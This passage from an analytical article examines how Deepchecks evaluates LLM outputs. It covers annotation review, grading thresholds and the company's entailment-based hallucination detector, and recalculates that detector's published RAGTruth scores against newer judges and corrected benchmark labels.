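Reviewers who read only the answers marked bad will miss bad answers that were marked good. Deepchecks' *AI-Assisted Manual Annotations* recommends starting with the outputs that the software estimated to be good, then moving to the bad and the unknown. Reviewers can see the estimated label and the reasons for it, which should make them faster but may nudge them towards agreeing. A team that wants to measure the software's accuracy would do better to hide the estimates until the reviewers have finished.

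### Exceptions

Changing a threshold to correct one grading mistake can create another. Deepchecks describes a meeting scheduler that correctly told users it couldn't open someone's calendar. Experts approved these responses, but the software marked them bad because the calendar tool's "no access" reply scored only 3 out of 5 for completeness. Deepchecks suggests lowering the failure threshold to 2, though this would also pass any other tool result that scored 3, including incomplete ones.

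It is safer to write a separate rule for the exception. For example, a medical demonstration in Deepchecks' *Identify Problems Using Properties, Estimated Annotations and Insights* labels the model's refusal to answer as good when the search found too little information. The team should still count the failed search separately.

Labelling errors compound over many steps, as an agent's own errors do, because one bad step makes the whole session bad. If the rules wrongly fail 2% of good steps, a faultless session of 20 steps has a 33% chance of being labelled bad, again assuming the errors are independent. Deepchecks lets teams exclude types of step that matter less.

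### Using judges to save human work

Teams can also use a judge to reduce the number of human labels they need, though they still need some. Suppose a judge compares two versions of an application on 10,000 questions and prefers the new one 60% of the time. People grade a random 500 of these and prefer the new version 55% of the time, while the judge prefers it on 62% of the same 500. Because the judge's figure is two points higher on the sample than on the full set, the sample probably favoured the new version, and a simple correction lowers the human figure from 55% to 53%. The judge's bias towards the new version cancels out because it affects both the 60% and the 62%.

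*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, a paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, introduces a method that combines human and LLM feedback while keeping such win rates unbiased. The method reduced the human annotations needed by up to 12.2% with an off-the-shelf evaluator and up to 24.8% with a fine-tuned one. A comparison that would have needed 1,000 human labels would therefore still need at least 878 or 752, respectively.

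These savings are modest, and they apply to an average over many answers. To stop a false promise of a refund from reaching a customer, the shop needs a reliable verdict on that one answer.

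## How the Deepchecks hallucination detector works and how well it did

In April 2025 Deepchecks published the method behind its groundedness score. *Grounded in Context* (Gerner, Madvil and colleagues, 2025) describes the detector's six steps and gives its results on a public benchmark. All thirteen authors are from Deepchecks, and Tannor is listed last.

The detector relies on entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "Customers may return unworn shoes within 30 days of delivery" entails "Customers may return unworn shoes two weeks after delivery". Natural language inference (NLI) models estimate how likely it is that one text entails another. Many also distinguish contradiction from lack of support, but this detector uses only the probability of entailment. It therefore treats offering a refund that the policy rules out as the same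 kind of fault as offering a free pair of socks that the policy never mentions.

Deepchecks' NLI model can process only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, far fewer than a typical set of retrieved documents contains. To work within this limit, the detector looks up a few passages for each claim, as in RAG.

### From an answer to a score

Suppose the shoe shop's assistant writes: "Sorry they don't fit! You have 30 days from delivery to return sale shoes. They must be unworn. We'll refund your card." The detector would process this answer as follows:

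1. It splits the answer into claims of at most 60 tokens. Gerner and colleagues found that this limit covered almost all claims without cutting sentences in unnatural places.
2. A small classifier removes text that makes no factual claim, such as "Sorry they don't fit!". No returns policy could entail an apology, so leaving it in would lower the score for no good reason.
3. It splits the context into passages short enough for several to fit in the 512-token window alongside a claim.
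4. It retrieves the most relevant passages for each claim. A longer claim leaves room for fewer of them.
5. The NLI model estimates the probability that the retrieved text entails the claim.
6. A final function combines the claims' scores into one, giving more weight to the failures.

With invented probabilities, the three remaining claims might score like this:

| Claim | Probability of entailment (invented) |
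|---|---|
| You have 30 days from delivery to return sale shoes. | 0.97 |
| They must be unworn. | 0.95 |
| We'll refund your card. | 0.04 |

The plain average is 0.65, so the answer would pass at a threshold of 0.5 despite the false promise. A false claim lowers the average less in a longer answer. If nine claims scored 0.97 and one scored 0.04, the average would be 0.88.

Counting any score below 0.5 five times would reduce the three-claim answer's score to 0.30, and taking the lowest score would reduce it to 0.04. Deepchecks has not published the function it uses to combine scores. In their 2026 paper, Gerner and colleagues describe it only as "a dedicated averaging method".

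*Luna* (Belyi, Friel and colleagues, 2024) describes a rival small detector that uses the strictest option, scoring the whole answer by its least supported token. This causes more false alarms, because the chance of an error grows with the number of claims in an answer, as it does with the number of steps an agent takes.

Some claims need support from more than one passage. For example, one page of the policy might give the 30-day limit and another might say that the limit covers sale shoes. Gerner and colleagues size the passages so that several fit in the window together, but their formula scores each claim against one passage at a time, and they also don't explain how the detector merges those scores. If it never reads the two pages together, it could fail a claim that the policy fully supports.

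### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain hallucinations. A detector flags 15 answers, and 12 of those really are hallucinated. Its precision is 80%, because 12 of its 15 flags were right, and its recall is 60%, because it caught 12 of the 20 hallucinated answers. F1 is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score means little unless the reader knows which class it describes. Here F1 is 69% when "hallucinated" is the positive class, meaning the one the detector is trying to find. When "grounded" is the positive class, the same verdicts give an F1 of 93%. The detector passed 85 answers, including 77 of the 80 grounded ones, so its precision is 91% and its recall is 96%.

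### The published results

Deepchecks used the benchmark that Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built in *RAGTruth*. The researchers had six language models answer everyday questions from three retrieved passages, write overviews of restaurants and bars from structured data and reviews, and summarise news articles. Two people independently marked the hallucinated words in each response, and they agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained any. The test set has 150 inputs for each task and six responses to each input, for a total of 2,700 responses.

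Gerner and colleagues first tested a version of their method built from public components and reported an F1 of 72%. With Deepchecks' own NLI model and better splitting and retrieval, F1 rose to 83%. They compared this with published results for other detectors:

| Detector | Questions | Data-to-text | Summaries | Overall F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-HAT | 74.8 | 91.6 | 67.6 | 83.9 |
| Grounded in Context | 90.1 | 72.2 | 86.2 | 83.05 |
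| LettuceDetect (large) | 70.2 | 88.5 | 59.7 | 79.2 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-2-13B | 68.2 | 88.1 | 59.1 | 78.7 |
| Luna | 51.3 | 75.9 | 52.5 | 65.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo prompt | 45.6 | 78.3 | 47.6 | 63.4 |

RAG-HAT is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on RAGTruth. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) presents a 396-million-parameter model, also trained on RAGTruth, that labels each token as supported or hallucinated. Deepchecks kept RAGTruth out of its training data, which makes the test harder for its detector. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) suggests that each RAGTruth task may have its own quirks, which a detector trained on the dataset could learn.

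On these figures, Deepchecks' detector almost matched the best rival despite lacking that training. Gerner and colleagues attributed its weak data-to-text result to the difficulty of splitting formatted data and to a shortage of such data in training. Most of the structured examples it was trained on involved extracting isolated facts.

### Checking the comparison

The overall scores were calculated in two different ways. Deepchecks averaged its detector's precision and recall across the three tasks and derived F1 from those averages, while the rivals' totals pool all 2,700 responses. Averaging by task would lower fine-tuned Llama's precision from 76.9% to 70.3% and RAG-HAT's F1 from 83.9% to 78.0%.

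Deepchecks' detector did worst on data-to-text, the task where every rival did best. Rivals can score high on this task more easily because most data-to-text responses contain hallucinations. The GPT-4-turbo prompt flagged all 900 responses and still got an F1 of 78.3%. A detector scored on how well it recognises *grounded* responses would show the opposite pattern, because few data-to-text responses are grounded.

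Gerner and colleagues don't state which class they treated as positive. They write in their abstract that the method "identifies unsupported claims with an F1 score of 0.83", which suggests that hallucinations were the positive class, but the numbers suggest that they weren't.

Across the whole dataset, Niu and colleagues found hallucinations in 29% of answers to questions, 69% of data-to-text responses and 30% of summaries. The exact number of hallucinated responses in the test set can be calculated from published recall scores. Kovács and Recski's two models had recalls of 71.25% and 75.00% on questions, which correspond to 114 and 120 of 160 hallucinated answers. The same method gives 579 hallucinated data-to-text responses and 204 hallucinated summaries.

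All six of Deepchecks' precision and recall figures are consistent with counting grounded responses rather than hallucinations. On questions, for example, the detector would have passed 769 answers, including 680 of the 740 grounded ones. Counting hallucinations doesn't fit the reported 87.1% recall on summaries, because catching 177 of the 204 hallucinated summaries gives 86.8% and catching 178 gives 87.3%. The precision on questions doesn't match a whole number of hallucinations either.

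The recalculated scores below follow from those counts, assuming Deepchecks used the full test set and its original labels. None of the papers gives these scores.

| F1 (%) | Questions | Data-to-text | Summaries | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepchecks' detector, as published | 90.1 | 72.2 | 86.2 | 83.05 |
| Calling every response grounded, scored on grounded responses | 90.2 | 52.6 | 87.2 | 78.8 |
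| Deepchecks' detector, scored on hallucinations | 48.8 | 81.0 | 50.8 | 68.9 |

On this reading, software that approved everything would have slightly outscored the detector on questions and summaries. It would also have beaten the version built from public components, if Deepchecks scored that version the same way. Data-to-text would be the detector's best task, as it was for every rival, so the weakness Deepchecks tried to explain may largely come from which class it counted.

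If scored on detecting hallucinations, the detector would have caught 604 of the 943 hallucinated responses and wrongly flagged 207 grounded ones. Its pooled F1 of 68.9% is ten points below LettuceDetect's and fifteen below RAG-HAT's. A different threshold might raise the F1, since one chosen for identifying grounded responses may not be the best for detecting hallucinations.

The detector would still lead the methods that Gerner and colleagues list as not trained on RAGTruth. They put Luna in the trained group, although Belyi and colleagues describe training it on their own question-answering data and using RAGTruth to test it on other tasks. Deepchecks' detector beats Luna by 3.5 points when all responses are pooled, but by only 0.3 when the tasks are averaged.

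The other reading, that the published scores describe hallucinations, is more favourable to Deepchecks. The detector's average across tasks would then be 82.8%, ahead of RAG-HAT's 78.0%, though pooling the responses instead gives Deepchecks about 78%, behind both RAG-HAT and LettuceDetect. But under this reading the figures don't fit the test set, and Deepchecks would have to lead RAG-HAT by 15 points on questions. The grounded reading is much more likely, though only Deepchecks can confirm it.

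### Newer judges and detectors

The LLM judges in Deepchecks' comparison ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Two papers from 2026 report results for newer models on the same benchmark.

Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIN*, tested GPT-5.4-mini without training it for the task, and Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, after training it on labelled examples. Vukovic, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly whether a response was faithful. They also had it turn the source into a database, query the database for facts relevant to the response, and then reconsider its verdict.

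| F1 for hallucinations (%) | Questions | Data-to-text | Summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 71.4 | 91.0 | 71.6 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a database | 58.5 | 88.4 | 66.9 | 71.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0 | 86.2 | 57.3 | 67.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 45.9 | 85.0 | 54.0 | 61.6 |
| Deepchecks' detector, recalculated | 48.8 | 81.0 | 50.8 | 60.2 |

Parchiev and colleagues set the thresholds, including GPT-5.4-mini's, using labelled training data, which gave their judges some advantage. Even so, the table suggests that by 2026 a cheap general-purpose judge matched Deepchecks' 2025 detector, and stronger judges were available by the end of 2026.

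Like GPT-4-turbo, Gemini flagged too many correct answers when asked directly. It caught 97.5% of the hallucinated answers to questions, but only 30% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. Using the database raised precision to 43% but lowered recall to 92.5%. The method's weak point is converting text into a database. Vukovic and colleagues checked 150 source documents by hand and found that about 15% of the databases had lost some information.

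Small models have improved too. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) presents a 2-billion-parameter detector with an F1 of 81.8% on RAGTruth, close to RAG-HAT's 83.9%. Deepchecks' preference for small models is therefore still reasonable, but the best ones were trained on labelled examples of the task.

That training may not carry over to other kinds of output, so a company that wants to check agents can't assume that a detector that scores well on news summaries will do as well on code. On answers from coding agents, the original LettuceDetect scored 68%, while the new detector, trained for a wider range of material, scored 84%. MiniCheck-7B caught every hallucinated answer, but half of the answers it flagged were not hallucinated.

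### Errors in the answer key

All these scores depend on RAGTruth's human labels, which are incomplete. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *RT4CHART* that a second annotation of 408 responses increased the number of marked hallucinations from 86 to 865. They then audited the test set themselves and found 1.68 times as many hallucinated responses as the original annotators had.

Some of the errors are easy to miss. One source said 100 people fell ill, 95 passengers and 5 crew, and the model turned this into "100 passengers and 5 crew". Others are pedantic to point out, such as a summary that changed a plaintiff's name from "Joe Doe" to "John Doe", which the annotators had overlooked.

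The new labels change how detectors compare. On the 408 re-annotated responses, LettuceDetect was right about 92% of the responses it flagged but caught only 23% of the hallucinated ones. GPT-4o mini, an old and cheap model, caught 63% with a single prompt and was right about 86% of the responses it flagged. So some of the "false alarms" that lowered the LLM judges' scores on the original labels may have been real hallucinations.

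Yu and colleagues' audit may favour LLM judges, because an LLM selected the responses they reviewed. When they checked 70 of the responses the LLM had not selected, more than 98% of the labels were right. They did not test Deepchecks' detector. Some of its 207 apparent false alarms could be real hallucinations, and some responses that it correctly passed under the old labels could also contain hallucinations.

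Careful annotation doesn't remove the problem entirely. For a different benchmark, *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that individual annotators were about 77% accurate after two rounds of training. When two of them agreed, accuracy was 89%.

### Deepchecks' later tests

In their 2026 paper, Gerner and colleagues compared the detector with RAGAS and LangSmith, two tools that used GPT-4o as a judge. This time they used ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen grounded answer scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrounded one. An ROC-AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The measure doesn't depend on a threshold or on which class counts as positive, so it avoids the uncertainty in the RAGTruth results.

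Deepchecks scored 0.86 on a sample from TRUE, a collection of 11 human-labelled datasets, against 0.65 for RAGAS and 0.63 for LangSmith. On biomedical questions the gap was smaller, at 0.84 against 0.80 and 0.78. These results are stronger evidence than the RAGTruth table for the company's claim that it outperforms LLM judges, although GPT-4o was already old when the paper appeared in May 2026.

Gerner and colleagues warned in 2025 that real data is noisier than curated benchmarks. They expected their detector to struggle with real data because its short context window fits only a few passages, which makes it easier to miss the one that supports a claim. They hoped a newer model that can read 8,192 tokens would help.

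The 2026 paper tests Deepchecks' overall good-or-bad label, which combines groundedness with other properties, on sets of 100 examples, half of them good. On three public datasets, the label was right 94% to 96% of the time. The researchers made the bad examples in those sets by deliberately corrupting good answers, which may have made them easier to spot. Accuracy was 81% on job candidates' work histories from one client and 70% on another client's technical support questions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 78% for the second. RAGAS and LangSmith did worse on both clients' data, with accuracies between 46% and 58%, where guessing would have scored about 50%.
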